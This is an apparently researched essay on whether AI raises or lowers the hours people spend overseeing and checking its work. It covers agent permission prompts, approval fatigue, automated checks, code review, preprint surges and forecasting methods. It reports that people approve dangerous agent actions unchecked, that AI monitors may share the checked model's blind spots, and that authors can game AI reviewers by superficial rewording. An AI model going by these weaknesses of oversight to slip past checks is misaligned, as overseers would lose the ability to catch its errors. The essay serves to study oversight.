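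Inside Anthropic, people intervened less often as Claude Code improved. Between August and December 2025, interventions fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A 64% increase in the number of sessions would cancel that decrease. Claude Code's user base outside the company doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so total interventions may well have risen. But the intervention and user figures cover different groups of people and different months, so they can't show whether the total rose.

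People can also approve an action without checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The testers showed the loss of attention that Bainbridge described, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

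The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its customers can safely stop approving actions. Even so, users seem to take more care when a check is rare and covers something important. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions.

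In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the requests with an automated check for many of its customers. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. The requests to the user resume if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

This undermines forecasts that treat σ as fixed. AI could not easily replace human time when a person had to approve an agent's actions, but it can do so much more easily when a system does the checking. In the earlier example with e at 1.2, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 turns a 2.1% increase in human hours into a 2.4% decrease.

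People can also supervise agents in advance. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes anticipatory oversight, in which people decide, before a system starts or between its periods of operation, what it may do. One rule can cover thousands of actions, so the hours spent on oversight need not grow with the amount of work agents do. But people can be careless when writing rules, just as they can when approving requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

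If people spend fewer hours on oversight, they may therefore spend less time on it than is needed. More human time doesn't guarantee safety either. *READY or Not* (2026), which treats supervision as a costly resource that companies have to budget, cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People also need separate time to check the agents' finished code before anyone relies on it.

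### Error rates and the cost of a miss

The same improvement in AI can remove human checks from one job and multiply them in another. Suppose a person can check an AI decision in two minutes, at a cost of $2, and catches 80% of errors. The check is worth making if

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of a missed error > cost of the check

If a missed error costs $500, checking saves money when the AI is wrong more than 0.5% of the time. If a missed error costs $50,000, that threshold falls to 0.005%.

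Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the number of decisions grows from 10,000 to 100,000 because the AI is better and cheaper.

| Cost of a missed error | Hours of checking before | Hours of checking after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | 333 | 0 |
| $50,000 | 333 | 3,333 |

A company stops checking for the cheap errors because the checks now cost more than they save. It still has reason to check for the expensive ones, and the hours this takes will grow with the number of decisions until the AI becomes another 20 times more reliable. A forecaster who knows only that AI is becoming more accurate cannot tell whether the hours of checking will rise or fall.

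The result also depends on how well people check. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, checking for the $500 errors saves money only when the AI is wrong almost 3% of the time or more. People also tend to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. A company could respond by dropping the checks, or it could pay for breaks, training and a second reviewer, which would increase the hours spent on oversight. Remote staff for robotaxis can also cause errors. According to Markey's report, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote operator gave it incorrect information.

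This calculation explains most of the difference between the cases. The number of breast scans was fixed and a missed cancer does great harm, so the Swedish trial cut back on second readings but still had a radiologist read every scan. Robotaxi fleets are growing, but most requests for help are routine and the cars can wait safely, so a few people can serve many cars. With programming agents, the number of actions varies enormously, as does the harm a mistake can do, from a bad edit to a scratch file to the deletion of a company's database. The work of oversight is therefore unlikely to move in the same direction in every case.

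### Legal duties as a floor

The law can require a minimum number of hours of human oversight per case, however good the AI is. As long as that minimum is more than a company would choose on its own, better AI doesn't change the hours per case, and total hours rise whenever the number of cases does.

In 2023 China adopted a guideline requiring at least one remote safety worker for every three driverless taxis, Global Times reported. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70, and a fleet five times larger would need 5,000 even if the cars almost never needed help. One worker for every three cars is still less labor than one driver per car, but tripling the fleet would cancel the saving. Human Progress (2026) writes that China has since loosened the requirement, and that worries about taxi drivers' jobs were one reason it was imposed. If so, the rule was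 partly meant to require more hours of work than safety needed.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is much less specific. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively, but for most systems it sets no ratio of staff to systems and no minimum time per decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. At least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so a more accurate system can reduce the number of false matches but not the number of people who check each one.

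Companies do not have to comply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products. A forecast that European companies' oversight hours will fall could therefore be right for 2027 but wrong for 2028, even if the technology does not change.

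How much the hours rise will depend on what regulators accept as effective oversight. If they accept one trained person who can stop a system, a company could double its number of decisions without hiring anyone. If they expect a person to consider each refusal, hours will grow with refusals, as in the bank example. Even then, staff could meet a duty to review every case by spending 20 seconds on each. A rule that specifies who must review cases but not how carefully can therefore raise the hours needed for careful review much more than the hours staff actually spend.

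## Whether AI raises or lowers the demand for verification

People supervise AI systems while they run, and they also check what the systems have produced. Verification demand is the amount of checking that finished work, such as code, papers or reports, needs before anyone relies on it. People may do less checking than that. The amount they do, like oversight hours, depends on the number of items, the share that a person checks (the coverage) and the time per check.

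Suppose a journal's editors can check 100 papers a month, and authors who used to submit 100 now want to submit 150.

| What the editors do | Papers checked | What happens to the other 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a queue | 100 | They wait, and the queue grows by 50 a month |
| Cap submissions at 100 | 100 | Their authors never send them |
| Skip some checks | 100 | The journal publishes them unchecked |

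The editors check as many papers as before whichever option they choose, even though demand for checks has risen by half. A count of completed checks would not show this increase.

### The case for a rise in demand

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of checking it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work on its own across many kinds of task.) In simplified form, their two costs are:

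cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

Feedback delay is the time before a mistake shows up, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment. A firm automates a task if automating it costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It pays for a check only if the check costs less than it is willing to spend. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many of them anyway.

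Their argument depends on four premises:

- More computing power makes AI's work cheaper, but human time does not grow with AI's output.
- People become experts by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs reduces the future supply of checkers.
- The best experts' wages may rise faster than their speed, which would make their checks more expensive.
- AI cannot safely take over the checking, because it may share the blind spots of the AI that did the work.

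A hypothetical consulting firm shows why demand for checking might rise. A consultant spends ten hours writing a report, and a colleague spends two hours checking it. AI then cuts the writing to six minutes. Prices rise and fall with the hours worked, and demand for reports has an elasticity of 0.5.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing time per report | 10 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Checking time per report | 2 hours | 2 hours |
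| Reports | 100 | 239 |
| Total checking | 200 hours | 478 hours |
| Total human work | 1,200 hours | 502 hours |

Checking more than doubles, although total human work falls by more than half. Each check takes as long as before, so checking grows with the number of reports.

But the cost of checking also limits that growth. Even if writing were free, each report would still take two hours of human work, and customers would buy no more than 245. Output can grow much faster than checking only if firms skip the checks or leave them to somebody else. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen wherever a firm bears little of the cost of its mistakes. In Murray's MIT Sloan article *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini warns that without investment in verification "we're accumulating hidden risk". Their model therefore predicts a growing gap between the checking that work needs and the checking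 it gets, but not that people will spend more hours checking.

### Whether human checking can scale

The premise that human checking cannot scale is partly true by definition. In their model, Catalini and colleagues reclassify any check that a machine can measure, such as whether a program passes a test, as ordinary automated work. Verification then includes only the checking that people alone can do, and the model does not show how much such checking any real kind of work involves.

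People can also check a sample. If 2% of an AI's answers are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will usually have an error rate within about one percentage point of that, whether the AI wrote 10,000 answers or ten million. Sampling is enough when a few mistakes are tolerable, as in product descriptions, but somebody has to check every bridge design, because one missed error could make a bridge collapse.

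AI checkers are easy to scale, but they can be much less useful than they look if they tend to miss the same mistakes that the AI they check makes. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 5% of its reports. A checker that misses one in ten of those mistakes lets 0.5% of all reports through with an error. If a similar model misses six in ten because it has the same weaknesses, 3% get through.

Proof checkers avoid this problem. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small core program tests whether each step of a proof follows from fixed logical rules, so an invalid step fails even if it looks plausible to an AI. The program can also check proofs far too long for most referees to read closely.

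People still have to judge whether the theorem in the computer is the one they meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. A theorem can also be true but useless because its assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean will accept the proof.

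Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes much less time than reading the proof. If a referee used to spend 100 hours on a long proof and now spends five on the statement, the number of proofs has to grow 20-fold before the total checking time returns to its old level. So in mathematics AI could plausibly reduce the hours people spend checking correctness, even if it produces many more proofs. (They may spend more time deciding which of the new theorems are worth reading.)

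Most other work has no complete formal statement of what it should achieve. Software tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and a program can pass them all while solving the wrong problem. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked how reviewing had changed since AI began writing code, 71% agreed that they now focus more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% agreed that they spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed with the latter. Automatic checks may save these reviewers time on small errors, but judging the purpose of a change still takes human time.

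### Code review at one company

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which colleagues can review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. (This is a different He from the one whose team modeled AI's energy use.) In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

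By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The share that a person reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer had fallen from 39% to 21%. The table converts these shares to counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1-fold |
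| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |

The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled. They divided all pull requests, including those that no person reviewed, by the number of reviewers. If we count only the pull requests that a person reviewed, the load rose about 1.6-fold.

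People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (211, up from 89), so total review hours fell only if the average time per review dropped below about 42% of its old level. The study doesn't show whether it did, because the company's data include how long pull requests waited but not how long people spent reading them.

The company's total review hours probably rose. The shift toward approvals without comments probably reduced the average time per review, but people did more reviews both with and without comments. Even if approvals without comments took no time, total hours would have fallen only if reviews with comments took less than 60% as long as before. So large a drop is less likely because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, though AI tools may help people read faster.

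It is much less clear that AI caused the rise. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold partly because the company had about 1.5 times as many active developers. Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how output changed for developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output per developer 1.46-fold. If AI also caused the increase that all developers shared, the effect could be as large as 2.09-fold.

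The next table shows what each figure would mean for reviewers, assuming that AI caused the whole fall in coverage and did not affect the number of developers.

| | AI raised output 1.46-fold | AI raised output 2.09-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests with a human review | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Pull requests with a human comment | 0.8-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Time per review below which AI lowered hours | 90% of old level | 63% of old level |

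With the smaller estimate, AI would have reduced human review hours if reviews became only about 10% quicker, and the shift to quick approvals alone could have made them that much quicker. So reviewers probably spend more time on review than in early 2025, but that time may be higher or lower than it would have been without AI.

The demand for human review may differ from the amount people did. At the old rates of coverage, people would have reviewed 276 pull requests instead of 211 and commented on 121 instead of 65. Some of that additional review may no longer be necessary, because automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The number of reverts, which undo earlier changes, stayed about the same relative to all pull requests. This suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse, but developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. Security flaws can stay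 hidden for years, and less human review may make problems harder to notice.

Skipping checks can hide demand for verification, as the company's queues show. He and colleagues measured how long completed pull requests took from the start of a change to its completion. The threshold for the slowest tenth peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. Among pull requests with a human comment, that threshold was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times improved largely because more changes bypassed the slow queue.

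### When an AI reviewer attracts more work

Automated review may increase the number of changes people submit, much as widening a road leads people to drive more. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, tested this on GitHub, a website that hosts open-source software. GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025, but a human maintainer still decides whether to accept each change.

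Xu and colleagues studied 3,937 projects written mainly in Python, where 689 maintainers began working with the AI reviewer at various times and 1,902 never did. They compared the change in each adopter's monthly workload with the change among maintainers who had not yet adopted the reviewer. This removes the effects of fixed differences between maintainers and of events that affected everyone in the same month.

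After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each, which implies about 25% more comments in total. Pull requests from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%. Most of these bots are simple programs that make routine updates.

Xu and colleagues suggest that quick and predictable feedback makes contributing easier, so people submit more. Contributors may also learn to send the small changes that an AI reviews well. After adoption, the average pull request from a person added 14% fewer lines of code and changed about a third fewer files. Both explanations fit the data, but the researchers observed only what contributors submitted, not their reasons.

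Pull requests from people jumped in the first month, returned to their earlier level, and eventually fell below those in the comparison group, while pull requests from bots kept rising. Xu and colleagues propose that contributors lost motivation when they had less contact with human reviewers, and that they handed more work to bots. Since people submit most pull requests, a lasting fall in their contributions could outweigh the growth from bots. The 10% average therefore does not show whether maintainers will have more work in the long run.

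The effect on speed also depended on who wrote the change. At any given moment, maintainers were about 4% more likely to accept an open pull request with an AI review than one without if a person had written the reviewed one, and about 21% less likely if a bot had. AI review may save time on changes from people while bots add changes to the queue that take longer to accept.

Adoption was not random, which weakens the causal claim. A maintainer may turn to an AI reviewer because a project is growing, and the growth would have brought more pull requests anyway. A busy month also gives the AI more chances to appear. Xu and colleagues excluded the first pull request that the AI reviewed for each maintainer, but that doesn't remove either problem. They don't specify whether the AI's own comments count toward the 14%. If those comments count, part of the increase took no human effort to write,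 though someone may still have had to read them.

### Fewer comments per line, more lines

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined human review in the public code of 224 organizations with AI projects. In mid-2026, human reviewers wrote only 36% as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024 on pull requests with traces of AI use, and 46% as many on the others.

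Over the same period, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. If all code grew at that rate, the total number of human comments rose by 2% to 30%, even though each line received fewer. AI also tends to write longer code, so some of the fall in comments per line may reflect the extra length rather than less careful review.

A low rate of review may also have little to do with AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. But many of those were in projects that do little reviewing. In projects with pull requests from both AI and people, the two are reviewed at almost the same rate.

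| Share of pull requests | Written by AI | Written by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review | 71% | 65% |
| Any review by a person | 30% | 31% |
| Reviewed only by people | 6% | 17% |

People helped review about the same share of AI-written changes as human-written ones, although they more often worked alongside an AI reviewer when an AI had written the change. About 26% of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix an error, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate AI's code.

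Developers report more pressure when reviewing code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said of impatient colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

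Most respondents also thought AI had made their own reviewing better and faster. Yet people who used AI for review had, on average, slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. The tools may not have caused this, since people with too many reviews have the most reason to try them. But it suggests that faster reviewing has not been enough to clear the extra work. The survey measured difficulty rather than hours, so it is better evidence of rising demand than of more time spent checking.

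The rise in demand also depends on how much of the new code reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If a company checks every change, its checking could nearly triple. If it checks only what it releases, the number of checks might rise by 30%, though each release may contain more code. Releases may have grown less than code because review was slow, or because much of the extra code wasn't worth releasing.

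### Papers and bug reports

Outside software companies, the person who submits work often pays nothing for the check. AI can then greatly increase submissions, because the cost of checking doesn't limit them as it did for the hypothetical consultants.

Monthly submissions to arXiv, for example, where researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it called the limit a stopgap response to AI. Submissions still rose by about 4% in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

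Submissions might have risen even more without the cap, so the October figure does not show that the cap failed. The figure also understates how many papers people wanted to post, since it omits any that the cap kept out. If submissions later fall, the count alone won't show whether researchers are writing fewer papers or holding them back.

A conference can expand its checking instead. Xu and colleagues report that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 23,000 papers for its 2026 conference, and that AI produced reviews within a day. AI can therefore supply reviews on a scale that would be very hard for people to match, but this doesn't show that it reduces the need for human judgment. Xu and colleagues also cite Baumann and others, who found that AI reviewers' opinions are more alike than people's and that authors can raise their scores by having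 AI superficially reword a paper. If authors learn to do that, organizers may need people to check the reviews as well as the papers.

The open-source project curl, which makes software for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. It ended the payments in January 2026 after a surge of poor AI-generated reports took up its maintainers' time and revealed few real problems. A false report may take a minute to generate and an hour to disprove, so 60 people who each spend a minute can create more than a week's work for one maintainer. Ending the payments reduced the incentive to submit reports and could save maintainers time, but the software would need just as much checking for real flaws.

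These cases support a forecast that demand for verification will rise where work is easy to submit, someone else has to check it, and no machine can settle whether it is good. The forecast is weaker where the producer pays for the check, and demand may fall where a machine can do nearly all the checking, as with formal proofs. Hours of human checking are harder to predict than demand because the people who receive the work can make submitters wait, cap submissions, or check a smaller share of them.

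They can also make the sender do more of the checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Suppose such a rule leads a contributor to spend 20 extra minutes checking a change and saves the maintainer ten. Total human checking then rises by ten minutes, although a study of maintainers alone would record a fall.

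## Methods for forecasting a direction and scoring the forecast

A forecaster can sometimes predict a direction without numbers. They can write down the quantities involved, draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, and mark the arrow plus if more of the cause means more of the effect and minus if it means less. Multiplying the signs along a path gives the direction of the effect along that path. If every path from the technology to the total being forecast has the same sign, the total moves in that direction. If the paths conflict, the direction depends on their relative strengths.

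### Signed causal diagrams

Suppose a software company gives its programmers AI tools that both write code and review it. Four arrows matter:

| Cause | Effect | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI tools | Changes submitted | + |
| AI tools | Waiting time for review | − |
| Changes submitted | Waiting time for review | + |
| Waiting time for review | Changes submitted | − |

The tools make changes easier to write, which raises submissions. They also shorten the wait, which encourages people to submit (two negative links multiply to a positive effect). Both paths are positive, so submissions rise. The paths to waiting time conflict, because AI review shortens the wait but the extra submissions lengthen it.

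The last two arrows form a feedback loop, since more submissions mean longer waits and longer waits discourage submissions. To see what the loop does, let T be the change in tools, and let S and W be the resulting changes in submissions and waiting time:

S = aT − bW

W = cS − dT

The letters a, b, c and d are the strengths of the arrows, all positive. Solving the two equations gives

S = (a + bd)T / (1 + bc)

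W = (ac − d)T / (1 + bc)

The loop adds the term bc to both denominators, which makes both effects smaller but cannot reverse either. Submissions rise whatever the strengths of the links, but waiting time rises only if ac is larger than d. Suppose the tools would add 20 changes a week if waiting time stayed the same (a = 20), each extra change adds half an hour to the wait (c = 0.5), and each extra hour of waiting discourages one change (b = 1). The wait is then 2.7 hours longer if AI review saves six hours (d = 6), and 2.7 hours shorter if it saves 14.

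Economists worked out much of the theory of predicting a direction from signs. In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), Samuelson argued that knowing only whether each effect is positive or negative seldom settles the direction of the overall effect in a model with many variables, because the effects along different paths are unlikely to all have the same sign. Economists therefore have to add other knowledge, for example that firms maximize profit or that the system returns to balance after a shock. In *The Scope of Qualitative Economics* (1962), Lancaster worked out which patterns of signs are enough by themselves to determine the direction.

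The ecologist Levins developed a similar method, loop analysis, to predict how a lasting change in one species affects the others. According to *On the History of Ecosystem Dynamical Modeling*, he meant it to complement detailed simulations, which gain precision and realism but lose generality. *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks* (Giordano and Altafini, 2017) proves that the signs of the interactions are enough to predict the direction of the effects in some kinds of network, including those in which species only help each other.

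Loop analysis assumes that the system stays close to equilibrium and that each effect always has the same sign, as *Application of loop analysis for the qualitative assessment of surveillance and control* explains. AI often breaks both assumptions, because its use can multiply within a year and people may respond strongly to a lower price at first and hardly at all later.

*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives a rule for choices that doesn't assume equilibrium or small changes. If a change in circumstances lowers the gain from doing more of something, the best amount falls or stays the same. A more accurate AI lowers the gain from each extra check of its decisions, so a bank that weighs costs and benefits will not check a larger share of them. This forecast doesn't require an estimate of how much the gain falls. But it covers only the share of decisions checked,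 and the total number of checks can still rise if the bank lets the AI make more decisions.

Ecologists have tested signed diagrams on real cases, with discouraging results. In *Testing Paradigms of Ecosystem Change under Climate Warming in Antarctica*, Melbourne-Thomas, Constable and colleagues (2013) examined a proposed explanation for the decline of chinstrap penguins, that it was caused by warming and growing competition for krill. They drew this explanation as a signed diagram and simulated warming and more krill fishing 1,000 times, giving the arrows random strengths each time. The penguins declined in only 26% of runs, compared with 55% in a more detailed diagram. Deleting the arrows from sea ice to the two penguin species in the simple diagram raised its figure to 84%, so the predicted direction depended on whether those two arrows were included.

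Adding detail to a signed diagram does not reliably help. *Is there a "sweet spot" of model complexity for qualitative models* (Tam, Lucey and colleagues, 2025) converted a numerical model of the sea off Nova Scotia into signed diagrams, some with all the links and some with only the strong ones. In most scenarios the diagram with every link agreed least with the numerical model, often because conflicting paths left the direction unclear. The paper also cites a North Sea comparison in which agreement ranged from 0 to 58%. Both studies compared models with other models, so they don't show which model was right about the sea.

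A small diagram is still a good way to start. In the software example, it shows that a forecaster who cares about waiting time should measure a, c and d, and that b doesn't affect the direction.

### Turning ranges into a probability

If the paths conflict, the forecaster has to estimate sizes. One way is to write the total as a product, such as activity times intensity, and give each factor a range. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the forecaster can add up the middle values. If the factors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) also add up. The total rises when the log of the combined multiplier is above zero. If that log follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s,

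probability of an increase = Φ(m / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, m / s is 0.33 and the probability is 63%. The median forecast is then an increase of about 11%, and the 90% range runs from a fall of 33% to a rise of 81%.

The probability depends on the width of the ranges as much as on the middle values:

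| Mean of the log | Standard deviation | Probability of an increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 95% |
| −0.05 | 0.06 | 20% |

A forecaster can raise the probability from 63% to 95% by assuming narrower ranges, without learning anything new. The last row assumes that the forecaster who gave 95% overlooked a response that lowers the total by about 14%. The probability should then have been 20%, and running the simulation more times would not have revealed the mistake. The shares of runs with the same sign that He and colleagues report have the same limitation. The form of the equation can also determine the sign before anyone chooses a range, as Saunders showed for models of energy use.

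Treating the factors as independent can also make the range too narrow. If two factors each have a standard deviation of 0.2 in logs, the standard deviation of their product, also in logs, is 0.28 when they are unrelated but 0.4 when they always move together. Multiplying factors also handles feedback badly. Wadud and colleagues point out that one multiplier can depend on another only if the dependence isn't circular.

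### Simulating feedback over time

System dynamics, which the engineer Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s, is designed for circular effects. The modeler lists stocks, such as the number of changes waiting for review, and flows, such as changes arriving and leaving each week. Equations connect the flows to the stocks, and a computer calculates each week's values from the previous week's. The results can show an effect reversing direction over time.

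Suppose a company's reviewers handle 100 changes a week, and an AI tool raises submissions from 100 to 120. The queue grows by 20 a week. The company hires more reviewers, who raise capacity to 130 after six months of training. By then 520 changes are waiting, and the queue takes another year to clear. A forecast of longer waits is right for the first 18 months, but after that reviewers have time to spare and waits may be shorter than before.

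The weakness of such models is that very different equations can fit the same past data. Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions*, used data from 110 laboratory ecosystems, each with three to five species of single-celled organisms counted daily for 19 days. For each ecosystem, they found 500 sets of parameters that fitted the counts about equally well. They then simulated suppressing one species to predict whether each of the others would increase or decrease. In 91% of cases, fewer than 85% of the fitted models predicted the same direction.

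Woodstock and Harris (2025), in *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, objected that ecologists have made accurate forecasts, although doing so is difficult. Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes‐Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, replied that they had claimed only that a good fit can be deceptive, not that all such models were unreliable. They had also tried a penalty for overfitting and a more nonlinear model, but neither helped.

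The 91% figure measures disagreement rather than error, because nobody tested the predictions by suppressing the species in the actual ecosystems. The result should still worry anyone who simulates the effects of AI, because the laboratory data covered every species under constant conditions, while a company's records of AI use are short, incomplete and affected by new AI models every few months. A modeler can at least check, as Lubiana Botelho and colleagues did, whether other models that fit the past equally well predict the same direction.

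### Experiments and early use

An experiment measures people's responses, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume them. The forecaster gives some people the new technology, or an imitation of it, and compares their behavior with how they behaved before or with the behavior of people who don't have it. The chauffeur experiments, which imitated self-driving cars, found a large increase in errand trips without passengers, which most models had left out.

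Short, small experiments like these miss slow responses and effects that need many users, such as congestion. They can also mislead when their results barely reach statistical significance. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) concludes that many such findings in economics, psychology and social science greatly overstate the true effect, because a small effect often reaches significance only when chance inflates the estimate. A forecaster who puts an overstated response into the break-even rule may predict an increase when the true response is too weak to produce one.

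Researchers can now also run experiments on simulated people. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments and recovered the direction of the human results, though not always the size. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), a similar method predicted the findings of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. It predicted some findings correctly nearly every time but got others wrong just as consistently, especially those involving ethnicity or social norms. Running the simulation again would not reveal these consistent errors.

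A language model can imitate how individuals usually answer and still fail to predict how a change in their circumstances affects them. In one test in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), choosing the prompt that best matched individual answers made the estimated effects less accurate.

Data from early use come from real people using the real technology. Their main weakness is that early conditions may not last. Waymo's first months in San Francisco would have given a poor forecast for 2025. Early adopters also tend to be the people with the most to gain. Early data are therefore more useful for estimating one factor in the total, such as empty miles per trip, than the total itself.

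### Past cases as a base rate

A forecaster can also find past cases that resemble the new one and count how often the total rose. If it rose in eight cases out of ten, 80% is a simple starting estimate. With so few cases, a more cautious rule adds one imaginary rise and one imaginary fall, which gives 9 out of 12, or 75%.

The hard part is choosing the cases. A forecaster could compare self-driving trucks to efficient engines, which usually save fuel despite some rebound, and expect fuel use to fall. But self-driving trucks also resemble changes that made travel easier, such as new interstate lanes, which reliably bring more driving, and on that basis the forecaster would expect fuel use to rise. Both classes are reasonable, and the choice between them may decide the forecast. It helps to ask which costs the new technology lowers. If a self-driving truck saves mainly on the driver's wages,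 it has less in common with an efficient engine.

A forecast based on past trends can depend heavily on the period chosen. Someone looking only at 2010 to 2018 would have expected efficiency to keep data centers' electricity use nearly flat, but the years just before and after suggest rapid growth. Famous cases also bias forecasts, because people remember Jevons's example of coal, where greater efficiency led to more consumption, but forget the many machines that saved fuel.

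### How well experts predict

Asking experts is quick, and experts can consider responses that a model leaves out, but their record is mixed. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked teams of social scientists to forecast 12 measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, for each month of a year. It compared their forecasts with those from three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend.

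| | First tournament | Second tournament |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | May 2020 | November 2020 |
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Measures on which scientists beat all three methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

In the first tournament, the scientists were on average no more accurate than 802 members of the public. The scientists did better when they used simple models and past data. The early months of the pandemic were unusually hard to forecast. The tournaments also scored the size of errors rather than the direction of change.

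Experts have also tried to predict the results of experiments. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analyzed predictions by 640 behavioral scientists and found them no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". The scientists systematically overestimated how well interventions would work. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, compared 53,298 forecasts with results from 66 projects. Forecasters again overestimated effects, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

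Averaging forecasts helps a great deal. In a study by DellaVigna and Pope, quoted in *Predict science to improve science*, the average forecast of 208 experts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

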